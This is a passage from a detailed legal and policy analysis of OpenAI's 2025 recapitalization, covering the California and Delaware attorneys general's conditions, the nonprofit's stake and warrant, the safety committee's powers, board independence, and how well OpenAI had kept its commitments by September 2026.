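Neither attorney general had a formal veto, but a long delay would have threatened OpenAI's funding. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, half of it dependent on the restructuring and the end of the caps, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. The investors from 2024 had their own deadline in October 2026. OpenAI's lawyers admitted to Bonta that its recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". They meant this as an argument for letting the restructuring go ahead, but it also showed him how much a lawsuit could cost the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general had needed only 23 days to get an injunction against the Hershey sale. A similar order against OpenAI, if it lasted long enough, might have cost the company $20 billion even if the state eventually lost.

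Suing would have been risky for the states too, so both sides had good reason to settle. A judge might have deferred to the directors' view that the mission needed more capital, and the attorneys general would then have won no conditions. If the states had won and the investors had left, they would have damaged the charity they were trying to protect, since nearly all its wealth was in the company.

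OpenAI could also leave California. Press reports in September 2025 said executives had discussed this, although the company said it had no plans to leave, and Altman later said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. A move would not have affected Delaware's authority, and California could have argued that it still had a claim over assets the charity had built up there. But a move would have hurt the state's economy. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs, tax payments and contribution of more than a billion dollars a year to that economy.

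None of that is part of the charity's purpose. Bonta nevertheless listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among his main concessions. The commitment makes the company easier to supervise, but it also recalls the defence of local jobs in the Hershey case. If OpenAI never intended to leave, it gave up very little by promising to stay.

In September the attorneys general added child safety to the negotiation. The previous month, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Jennings and Bonta wrote to OpenAI's board that its safeguards had not worked, and reminded it that they were still reviewing the restructuring. Safety was part of the charity's mission, so they had grounds to raise product safety that an attorney general reviewing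 a hospital sale might have lacked. The warning produced only a modest condition, that OpenAI would "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

The restructuring also needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft negotiated in its own interest. Its existing contract gave it no rights to AGI. The new one lets it use OpenAI's models, including any that count as AGI, until 2032. Microsoft also received about 27% of the company, worth $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The attorneys general kept the nonprofit in charge of the company but did not preserve its right to decide what happens to AGI.

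OpenAI gave California notice of the final deal on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office reached its agreement on 27 October, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the result a "hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The last stage was quick, but it followed more than a year of investigation and negotiation.

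### What the nonprofit received

Jennings put Owen Lefkon, her director of fraud and consumer protection, in charge of the talks, with help from outside lawyers at Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and analysts from the investment bank Moelis. Her spokesman, Mat Marshall, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) that such interventions do "not happen often" and usually concern hospitals. Jennings said one of her aims was a financially fair deal for the nonprofit.

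The nonprofit's stake grew during the negotiations. The Financial Times put it at about $30 billion in January 2025. In September, OpenAI said in Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that it would exceed $100 billion. The final figure was about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion.

Much of that increase came from the company's rising value. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and by January 2025 it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $340 billion, so a $30 billion stake was between 9% and 19% of the company. The same percentages of $500 billion would be worth $44 billion to $96 billion. The nonprofit's larger percentage therefore added between $34 billion and $86 billion, and the nonprofit also kept control, which it would have lost under the first plan. The attorneys general may not have caused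 all of this, because Musk's bid had also made a price of $30 billion harder to defend, and their share of the effect is uncertain.

Critics had proposed much higher figures. San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025) cited estimates of up to $157 billion in January, and by April the coalition was citing "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets". Those figures match valuations of the entire company, so they leave no room for the claims of investors and employees. In October 2024, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, had estimated the value of control alone at $30 billion or more, about a fifth of the company's value at the time. OpenAI's lawyers replied in May that the nonprofit needed no payment for control because it was keeping it. That was a fair answer to Weissman's estimate, though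 the nonprofit did exchange full management of the business for narrower powers.

### What were the capped profits worth?

The right to profits above the caps was probably the most valuable thing the nonprofit gave up, and it is the hardest to price. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who had followed the restructuring closely, argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Others considered the new 26% stake generous because the nonprofit's reported equity had been 2%. Which view is right depends on how successful OpenAI becomes.

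OpenAI has not disclosed its caps on payouts to investors and employees, but suppose they added up to $1 trillion. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received 2% of payouts until they reached that total, and all payouts after that. Under the new structure, it receives 26% of all payouts if it never sells shares and new investors never dilute its stake.

| Total paid to all owners over the company's life | Nonprofit's share under the old structure | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
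|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.32 trillion | $340 billion | $340 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus the warrant |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit until total payouts exceed the caps by about a third. Beyond that point the old one is better, by an amount that quickly becomes very large. Ignoring the warrant, if the only possible outcomes were $500 billion and $5 trillion, the old right would have been worth more on average as long as the larger outcome had at least a 4% chance. Small changes in an analyst's assumptions about extreme success could therefore change the assessment of the deal from good to very bad for the charity.

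OpenAI can reasonably answer that the old structure would never have produced the outcome in the bottom row, because investors would not have paid for the necessary computing power if their returns were capped. The nonprofit would also have received its profits only after investors reached their caps, perhaps decades from now, whereas it can sell shares much sooner. Both points favour ordinary shares, but they do not show that 26% was the right stake.

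The warrant is supposed to make up for some of the loss. It gives the nonprofit additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year. If the company issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make it worth $5 trillion. In the example, the warrant would have to raise the nonprofit's stake to about 80% to match what it would have received under the old structure. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for speed when caution might be better for the public.

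### Can outsiders check the price?

Outsiders can check very little of the exchange. OpenAI has published the nonprofit's percentage stake and its approximate value. When the deal closed, OpenAI said the warrant gave "significant additional equity" but did not say how many shares. Not For Private Gain complained in November 2025 that it could not fully assess the exchange without the warrant's terms and the details of the old profit caps.

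Jennings's announcement says that Moelis helped her office "fully analyze" the transaction, but doesn't give the bank's calculations or conclusion. According to California's memorandum, Bonta agreed not to object in reliance on information from OpenAI and its advisers, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. If OpenAI left out any material fact, his promise no longer holds.

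The fairness test in *Oberly v. Kirby* covers both the bargaining and the price, but neither Jennings's announcement nor the memorandum identifies who bargained for the nonprofit against its fellow investors. The attorneys general may have seen convincing evidence that both were fair. The money was supposed to be the public's, and the public would need at least the warrant's terms, the old caps and Moelis's assumptions to judge whether the deal was fair.

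## What did OpenAI promise the two states, and can they enforce it?

Outsiders can read most of what OpenAI promised about running the company after the recapitalization, though they cannot check the recapitalization's price. The California Attorney General (2025) published the signed memorandum, which has 28 numbered paragraphs. Jennings published her Statement of No Objection on Delaware's website, and its conditions closely follow California's.

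Both states can go to court if OpenAI breaks these promises. But the Foundation controls the company only while it keeps its Class N stock, and neither state got it to promise to do so.

### The two documents side by side

Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September update, matched most of the paragraphs in the two documents to each other. The table groups these paragraphs by subject and adds each group's main weakness.

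| Subject | California paragraphs | Delaware paragraphs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control through Class N stock | 2, 7 | 1, 5 | Ends if the Foundation gives up the stock |
| Mission and directors' duties | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | OpenAI's principles are not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Charitable assets in California | 6 | None | Does not list the assets |
| Safety decisions and the SSC | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | No definition of a safety issue |
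| Access to the company's technology and staff | 13 | 11 | The Foundation has to ask |
| Board independence | 14, 15, 16, 21 | 12, 13, 14, 19 | The company's board judges its own members |
| Reports and meetings | 17, 18 | 15, 16 | No required contents |
| Notice and paid experts | 19, 20 | 17, 18 | Notice without a veto |
| Headquarters in California | 1 | None | Gives way to the directors' other duties |

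Only California's memorandum covers where OpenAI is based, and the commitment to stay in the state is weaker than the California Attorney General made it sound. Paragraph 1 makes that commitment subject to the Foundation's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded that moving to Texas would serve the mission, they would have to give California 21 days' notice, and the state would struggle to stop them.

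### Control and mission

The Class N stock gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Paragraph 2 also gives the Foundation the power to remove them, but doesn't call that power "sole". Not For Private Gain explained in November 2025 that this is because the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

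Stockholders would currently struggle to win that vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favour, so Microsoft alone could block it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. But if the Foundation sold its shares, as it is free to do, it would lose this protection against removals, and directors might take more care not to annoy investors.

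Paragraph 7 also requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change, as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock. Three of these are selling the company or its material assets, amending the company's governance guidelines, and rewriting the article of the certificate that contains the mission. The other three approval requirements protect the Class N stock. For example, the company needs approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares.

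These vetoes cover changes to the company's structure, not its business decisions. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit could tell the company what to charge or which contracts to accept. Now, except on safety and security, if the nonprofit dislikes such a decision, it can only replace the directors.

The company's mission must be identical to the Foundation's, which paragraph 3 preserves "as of the Recapitalization". Read literally, that phrase fixes the mission only on that day. The Foundation rewrote its own purpose in 2020 and could do so again without first notifying California. But the company's mission would then have to change too, and the Foundation must notify California of that change, so the state would probably learn of the rewrite.

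In paragraph 4, OpenAI promised only that the company would publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter includes an unusual commitment to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain. The group also welcomed it, but said the commitment to help a rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

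### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's directors would normally have to balance mission and profit, and Not For Private Gain had pointed out before the deal that only the certificate of incorporation could free them from this. Paragraph 8 does so for "safety and security issues", on which the directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Because the rule is in the certificate, it binds whoever sits on the board.

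A stockholder might argue that a certificate cannot override the balancing of interests that Delaware's PBC statute requires. The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of the state's corporation law, under which directors manage a corporation unless its certificate provides otherwise. A stockholder who bought shares knowing about the rule would probably get little sympathy, but the question is unsettled.

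Suppose tests of a new model turn up a behaviour nobody understands. Three more months of testing would probably explain it, but the delay would cost the company $3 billion in sales. Under the ordinary PBC standard, the directors could count the lost sales as a harm to stockholders and release the model if they thought the risk was small, but Paragraph 8 forbids them to count that loss.

The directors could still argue that the $3 billion would have paid for safety research, or that a less careful competitor would get ahead during the delay. The rule allows these arguments because they are about the mission. OpenAI has maintained since 2019 that it needs a great deal of money to pursue its mission, so a director who wants to release a model will usually have a permitted reason. The rule should still help an attorney general, because minutes full of revenue forecasts would be evidence of a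 breach in a safety decision. Under the ordinary standard, they would show only that the directors were doing their job.

### Who decides what counts as a safety issue?

Neither state's document defines "safety and security issues". Paragraph 8 includes everything that members of the SSC do in that role, so any matter the committee takes up should count. If the committee can also choose what to take up, its reach is very wide. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded a week after the deal, host Rob Wiblin suggested that there would then be "almost no limit" to the constraints it could put on OpenAI's releases. But the company's board could decide that a matter was purely commercial and never send it to the committee. Paragraph 8 doesn't name anyone to settle such a disagreement.

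The answer may be in two documents that OpenAI has not published. One is a resolution of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, which lists the committee's powers. The other is a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI agreed to send the contract to California's attorney general, who should therefore know more about the committee's powers than the public does. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish both documents.

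Many decisions that could affect how AGI turns out probably fall outside the rule. Lobbying is one, since the directors may apparently weigh profits when they decide whether to oppose a safety law. Military work is a harder case, and Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Spending on data centres may make it very hard for OpenAI to delay a product later, even though the spending looks purely financial. In October 2025, Altman put the company's commitments over the next few years at $1.4 trillion.

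The rule also applies only to directors, while employees make most day-to-day safety decisions. It does not stop an engineer from considering cost when deciding how closely to monitor an overnight test.

### What the safety committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. Under paragraph 11, it can require "mitigation measures", including a halt to a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own release standards. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives whatever information its directors regularly receive. This helps only if managers keep those directors informed, because paragraph 10 does not entitle him to a report that managers never showed them.

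It is less clear whether the committee can stop work on an unreleased OpenAI model. Paragraph 9 covers "model development and deployment", which ought to include training and internal tests, but paragraph 11, which grants the power to halt, mentions only releases. The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an unreleased model can also do harm.

In November 2025 the committee's other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom also sat on the company's board. Only the chair has to stay off that board, and neither state set a minimum budget or required expertise. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on its members. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence.

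Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write Not For Private Gain's analysis, spoke fairly highly of the four members to 80,000 Hours, but his main worry was that they would have no staff. Four part-time directors cannot check the safety work of a company with thousands of employees, and he called leaving the job to them alone "a big failure mode".

In paragraph 13, OpenAI agreed to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever people, research, models and other technology the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the committee could borrow 20 engineers to repeat the company's safety tests, as long as the Foundation's board supported the request. But most of that board's members would also be directors of the company, and the engineers would be checking the work of colleagues they expected to rejoin.

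### Directors, reports and notice

In paragraph 14, OpenAI agreed that within a year a second Foundation director would not sit on the company's board. Under paragraph 15, most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that the company's board believes could compromise their judgment. The journalist Garrison Lovely questioned this arrangement in his newsletter, Obsolete. Two watchdog groups had found that three of the directors OpenAI called independent, including D'Angelo, ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its success. If Lovely was right to doubt those three, only half of the company's board was clearly independent, since Altman, as chief executive, could not qualify.

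Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the company helps train the directors who oversee it.

The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. OpenAI could technically comply with paragraph 17 by listing its achievements, because the memorandum doesn't require the report to mention accidents, delayed models or disagreements with the Foundation. The meetings may be more useful to the states, since an attorney general who knows what to ask could learn a lot from them. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. OpenAI must also provide "timely information" about its operations.

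Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights or a move out of California. The 21 days do not begin until the notice includes every material fact. In paragraph 20, the Foundation agrees to pay for the attorney general's experts, but only for these transactions, so that paragraph would not require it to pay if California wanted a computer scientist to examine how the safety committee approved a model.

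### Was it a good deal?

Supporters mostly praised the agreement for keeping the nonprofit in control. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said he was "thrilled" that a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" would remain in charge while the company kept the flexibility to compete, although OpenAI's mission refers to humanity rather than to Americans specifically (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

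On the day the deal closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*). Kolter has since testified that the committee twice formally asked for models to be delayed, so Weissman's claim now looks too strong. Other critics focused on the overlap between the boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". A year later, critics of the deal noted in the *OpenAI Report Card* that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors were also on the company's board, even though OpenAI had done what paragraph 14 required.

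Not For Private Gain judged the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, mainly because of the mission-only rule, the committee's power over releases and the Foundation's right to choose directors. The attorneys general can still intervene if the Foundation keeps company directors who undermine the mission, or if the committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The group thought the attorneys general might even supervise OpenAI more actively than before the recapitalization, because they now have specific terms to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

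The group was right that the deal improved on OpenAI's first plan, but that plan is a low standard to judge it by. Whitmer himself thought the deal was better than that plan, but harder to call great compared with the structure it replaced, and "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) objected on investors' behalf that OpenAI raises money from people who want a profit, then lets "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to sacrifice. The mission-only rule makes this worse for investors because it bars directors from considering profit on safety questions. Most of the deal's other critics fear that the directors will never use their power. Both fears could prove justified if a board did nothing for years and then acted suddenly in a crisis.

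### Can a court enforce the promises?

The California memorandum lists the commitments under the heading "Representations". A representation is a statement of fact that the other side relies on, whereas a promise is about what someone will do. A false representation could release Bonta from his promise not to object, but that would help him little now that the deal has closed. If OpenAI breaks a promise, however, a court can order the company to keep it.

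Some of the paragraphs are plainly promises, such as the one under which the company "will provide" annual reports. It is less clear that the mission-only rule is a promise. In paragraph 8, OpenAI stated that the company's certificate "contains" the rule, and Delaware's version uses the same verb. OpenAI could argue that the statement was true when the deal closed and that it never promised to keep the rule.

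A court would probably reject that argument. The words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the whole list, and under paragraph 27 the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, which would be odd if the list only described the facts on one day. But paragraph 19 does not clearly require notice before the Foundation approves removing the rule. California would have to argue that removing the rule changed the company's mission, or rely on the Foundation's separate duty to give notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority.

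The attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation are the only parties to the memorandum, although many of the promises concern what the company, OpenAI Group, will do. The lawyer who signed for the Foundation was a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company. If OpenAI Group failed to publish its annual report, California would most naturally sue the Foundation for not making the company publish it. The Foundation would struggle to argue that it was powerless as long as it could replace the company's whole board.

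In paragraph 24, OpenAI consents to the jurisdiction of the San Francisco court, so California would not first have to argue that a Delaware corporation can be sued there. Jennings can sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Her Statement is written as a decision with conditions, so it may not be a contract, but Lovely reported that both attorneys general had reserved the right to go to court, and Whitmer believes that either could sue over a breach. The Financial Times quoted Jennings as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". If both states sued, two judges might interpret nearly identical sentences differently.

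The memorandum has no expiry date, but a future attorney general could agree to end it without asking a judge or telling the public, because it is a private agreement and not a court order.

Bonta gave up very little in return. In paragraph 28 he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", and paragraph 23 leaves both sides' rights in any other case as they were. He can no longer object to the recapitalization, but he can still bring any other claim he could have brought before, including one for breach of charitable trust. His November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack invoked consumer protection and nuisance law, so he did not need the memorandum to bring it. OpenAI also kept its rights, including the right to dispute California's authority.

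Neither state's list of commitments sets a penalty for breaking them. If OpenAI published its annual report six months late, California could ask for damages, but nobody could put a dollar figure on the harm to humanity. The state would do better to ask for a court order requiring OpenAI to publish the report. If OpenAI then complied, it would have paid some legal fees and suffered some embarrassment for the breach.

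Fixed fines might not have helped much. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant in its November lawsuit, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the Foundation and the company each committed a thousand violations, the fines would total $5 million, or 0.001% of what OpenAI was worth when it signed the memorandum. The states would have had more leverage if OpenAI had agreed to delay its next model whenever it was in breach.

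### If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock

Suppose that OpenAI Group has sold shares to the public and is worth $1 trillion. Its bankers expect the share price to rise by 20% if ordinary stockholders can elect the board. The company offers the Foundation new shares that would raise its stake from 26% to 30% in exchange for surrendering its Class N stock. The Foundation's holding would grow from $260 billion to $360 billion, and the Foundation's board votes to accept.

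The memorandum does not forbid the Foundation from giving up the stock. Under paragraph 2, that decision, "if ever", belongs to the Foundation's board. The board would have to give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which the memorandum does not define. OpenAI might argue that control had not changed, because no single stockholder would have a majority. But the company would presumably have to amend its certificate to let someone else elect the directors, and paragraph 19 requires notice of such an amendment too.

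California could then hire valuers at the Foundation's expense. If the notice left out something material, such as the bankers' advice, the 21-day period would not have started. The state might gain a few weeks this way, but it could not refuse permission. To stop the surrender, it would have to persuade the San Francisco court to issue an injunction. That took 23 days in the Hershey case, so California would have to start almost at once.

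California's best argument would be that the directors were abandoning the charity's purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* made this case against OpenAI's first plan, arguing that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public and exceed the powers that the nonprofit's certificate gives them (*ultra vires*). In paragraph 5 of the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the directors must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", so California could sue for breach of that agreement as well as breach of duty.

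The directors would answer that California had accepted in writing that they might one day give up the stock. They could add that $100 billion would pay for a great deal of medical research and AI safety work. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because Paragraph 2 settles who makes the decision, but the directors must still follow their duties when they make it. The second argument is serious, and a judge might well defer to it if independent directors had approved the exchange after careful study.

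Independent approval would be hard to arrange because all but two directors would also sit on the company's board. If those directors owned shares in the company, they would profit personally from the rise in the share price, and under *Oberly v. Kirby* they would probably have to prove that the exchange was fair. They could show without much difficulty that the price was fair, since the Foundation would be $100 billion richer. The states would have to convince the judge that the power to stop a dangerous model is part of the charity's purpose, and that the directors could not simply sell it to whoever made the best offer.

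Delaware might have the easier case. Its conditions include the same notice, and both the Foundation and OpenAI Group are Delaware corporations, so the Court of Chancery could decide the directors' duties and what happens to the stock together. Jennings would also avoid a dispute over which state's law applied.

If neither state acted in time, most of the memorandum would lose its effect. The Foundation's rights under paragraphs 2 and 7 would end with the Class N stock. The company's new board and stockholders could then remove the mission-only rule without the Foundation's approval. The safety committee's contract might survive, depending on its unpublished terms. The Foundation would still owe California annual reports from a company it could no longer direct. The attorneys general would still supervise a very rich charity, but it would have no more say over OpenAI's models than any other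 large stockholder.

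## Has OpenAI kept its promises about nonprofit control?

By September 2026, even OpenAI's best-informed critics had not identified a clear breach of its agreements with the two states. Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments that month. It rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight. It gave its harshest rating, "potentially noncompliant", to three: the mission-only rule on safety, the company's duty to support the Foundation, and the independence of the company's board.

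The group assumed that OpenAI had complied where it had seen no sign of a breach, and OpenAI keeps much of the evidence private. The table sorts the paragraphs of California's memorandum by what outsiders can confirm. The table includes a board appointment that OpenAI made after the group's review.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI promised | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headquarters in California | Met |
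| 2 | The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock | Met, but critics doubt that its directors use the control |
| 3 | The company shares the Foundation's mission | Met |
| 4 | The company publishes the OpenAI Charter | Met |
| 5, 6 | The Foundation's directors serve its mission and charitable purpose | Cannot be checked |
| 7 | The Foundation approves six kinds of change | No known breach |
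| 8 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The rule exists; critics doubt that directors follow it |
| 9 | A contract gives the safety committee an approval right | Cannot be checked |
| 10 | The committee's chair stays off the company's board but sees its information | First part met; second cannot be checked |
| 11 | The committee can halt releases | Met, on its chair's testimony |
| 12 | Continued work to reduce risks to teenagers | Disputed |
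| 13 | Free staff and resources for the Foundation | Disputed |
| 14 | A second Foundation-only director within a year | Met |
| 15 | A majority of independent directors at the company | Disputed |
| 16 | Conflict policies and three independent committees | Cannot be checked |
| 17 | A public report at least once a year | None by early September 2026 |
| 18 | Availability for meetings with California's office | Cannot be checked |
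| 19, 20 | Notice of major changes, and payment for experts to review them | No known change has required either |
| 21 | Annual training for directors on both boards | Cannot be checked |

### Two outsiders among eleven

In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised the US government, to the Foundation's board alone. He and Zico Kolter were then the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who were not also company directors.

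EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition Bracy and Aguilar wrote for, graded the company a year after the deal in its *OpenAI Report Card*. It accepted that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but called it the bare minimum and suspected it was a public relations move after the July attack on Hugging Face. The timing does look convenient, but Not For Private Gain had asked in November 2025 for a new director who understood safety, and Christiano fits that description better than almost anyone else OpenAI could have chosen.

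OpenAI met the deadline by enlarging the Foundation's board, without requiring anyone to leave the company's board. As a result, the number of directors serving on both boards rose from seven to nine during the year, although their share of the Foundation's board fell from 88% to 82%.

Two directors cannot outvote nine, but adding Christiano could make a practical difference. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a court gives more weight to a deal involving a conflict of interest if neutral directors approved it. If the company ever offered to buy the Foundation's Class N stock, Kolter and Christiano could form a committee, hire their own bankers and lawyers, and negotiate for the charity, which Kolter would have had to do alone before September. However, the memorandum doesn't require such a committee, and Not For Private Gain still asked in September whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyer.

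### Who counts as independent?

Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Not For Private Gain found that six of the nine had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and invests in several of its partners. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund. Vélez and Vince each run a bank that buys from OpenAI.

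OpenAI's board decides which of these ties disqualify a director from being independent. Eight of the nine directors are independent if only a job at OpenAI disqualifies them, but only three are if all of these ties do, which would put OpenAI in breach of the requirement for an independent majority. A majority is five, so OpenAI could concede that three of the five disputed directors are not independent and still comply.

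The spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Musk lost because he sued too late, revealed more about these interests. According to a court filing that the report card cites, Altman had stakes worth over $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that was in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion startup that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor's company, Sierra, was an official OpenAI partner.

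The contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker, has attracted the most criticism. According to the report card, it is worth $20 billion and OpenAI signed it about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned shares in Cerebras. This part of the charge is well supported. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that Cerebras lists them as investors on its website and disclosed the ties when it applied to sell shares to the public.

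It is harder to tell whether the contract was self-dealing, as the report card calls it. The larger a director's stake in a supplier, the more reason the director has to overpay it, and a 0.01% stake gives little reason. It also matters who approved the contract and whether anyone compared Cerebras's price with a competitor's. The coalition itself cites an OpenAI policy that requires leaders to disclose such interests, but a price can be unfair even if the interest was disclosed.

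D'Angelo's stake is probably the most relevant to nonprofit control, because in November 2025 he also sat on the Safety and Security Committee, which is supposed to slow OpenAI down when necessary. A supplier of computing power gains when OpenAI trains and releases models quickly.

### Did OpenAI drop safety from its mission?

According to the report card, OpenAI "quietly dropped" explicit references to safety from its nonprofit mission as part of the restructuring. The charge is based on the nonprofit's federal tax returns, in which American charities summarise their mission each year. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's summaries since 2016. The mission in the 2023 return was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but in the 2024 return it was only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

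Paragraph 3 of the memorandum protects different wording, the mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation". Since the nonprofit rewrote that certificate in 2020, its stated purpose has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, including by conducting or funding research. The word "safely" appears only in another sentence, which allows the nonprofit to support efforts to "safely distribute" the technology. The original 2015 certificate didn't mention safety.

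OpenAI removed the word from a summary but did not change its legal mission. The new summary is closer to the certificate than the old one. The OpenAI Foundation's website and OpenAI's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) use almost the same sentence. OpenAI appears to have kept its promise in paragraph 3.

The report card is also imprecise in some related claims. Its summary says OpenAI closed four safety teams after the restructuring, but its details spread the closures over roughly two years, and OpenAI disbanded two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. It also says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly, but paragraph 13 requires only that the company provide what the Foundation reasonably needs.

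Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, makes a better version of the complaint. He told Fortune that because neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be "hard to hold their boards accountable for it". Paragraph 8 makes this a substantive objection, because directors deciding a safety question have to work out how much risk is acceptable from a sentence about benefiting humanity.

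OpenAI responds that its mission includes safety. In a passage from its website that Fortune quotes, it describes the mission as "simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world". That is a sensible reading, and an attorney general could cite it against a board that ignored a danger. But OpenAI can rewrite its website without telling either state, whereas it must give California 21 days' notice before changing the mission in the company's certificate.

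The 2024 return also omits the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," which may be the better evidence of what changed. OpenAI could hardly go on describing itself that way once it had promised investors ordinary shares.

A similar question has come up about paragraph 4 of the memorandum, which requires OpenAI to publish its Charter. The Charter is still on the company's website, including the commitment to help a safer rival. But in April 2026 Altman published new principles, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found more political than the Charter and more concerned with the present. By June, OpenAI was saying that "five core principles" from the new document guided its work. The memorandum describes the Charter as the principles the company "will use" to carry out its mission, so California could fairly ask which document governs when they conflict.

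### Has the Foundation used its powers?

The best evidence that OpenAI has kept its promises is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the safety committee had formally requested two delays. He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is evidence that the committee has some real influence. But the public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long. The committee got its present powers in September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the memorandum.

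Testimony at the same trial from Taylor, the Foundation's chair, was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But under the memorandum, the Foundation is supposed to check the company's safety decisions, and Taylor described the company as doing that job itself.

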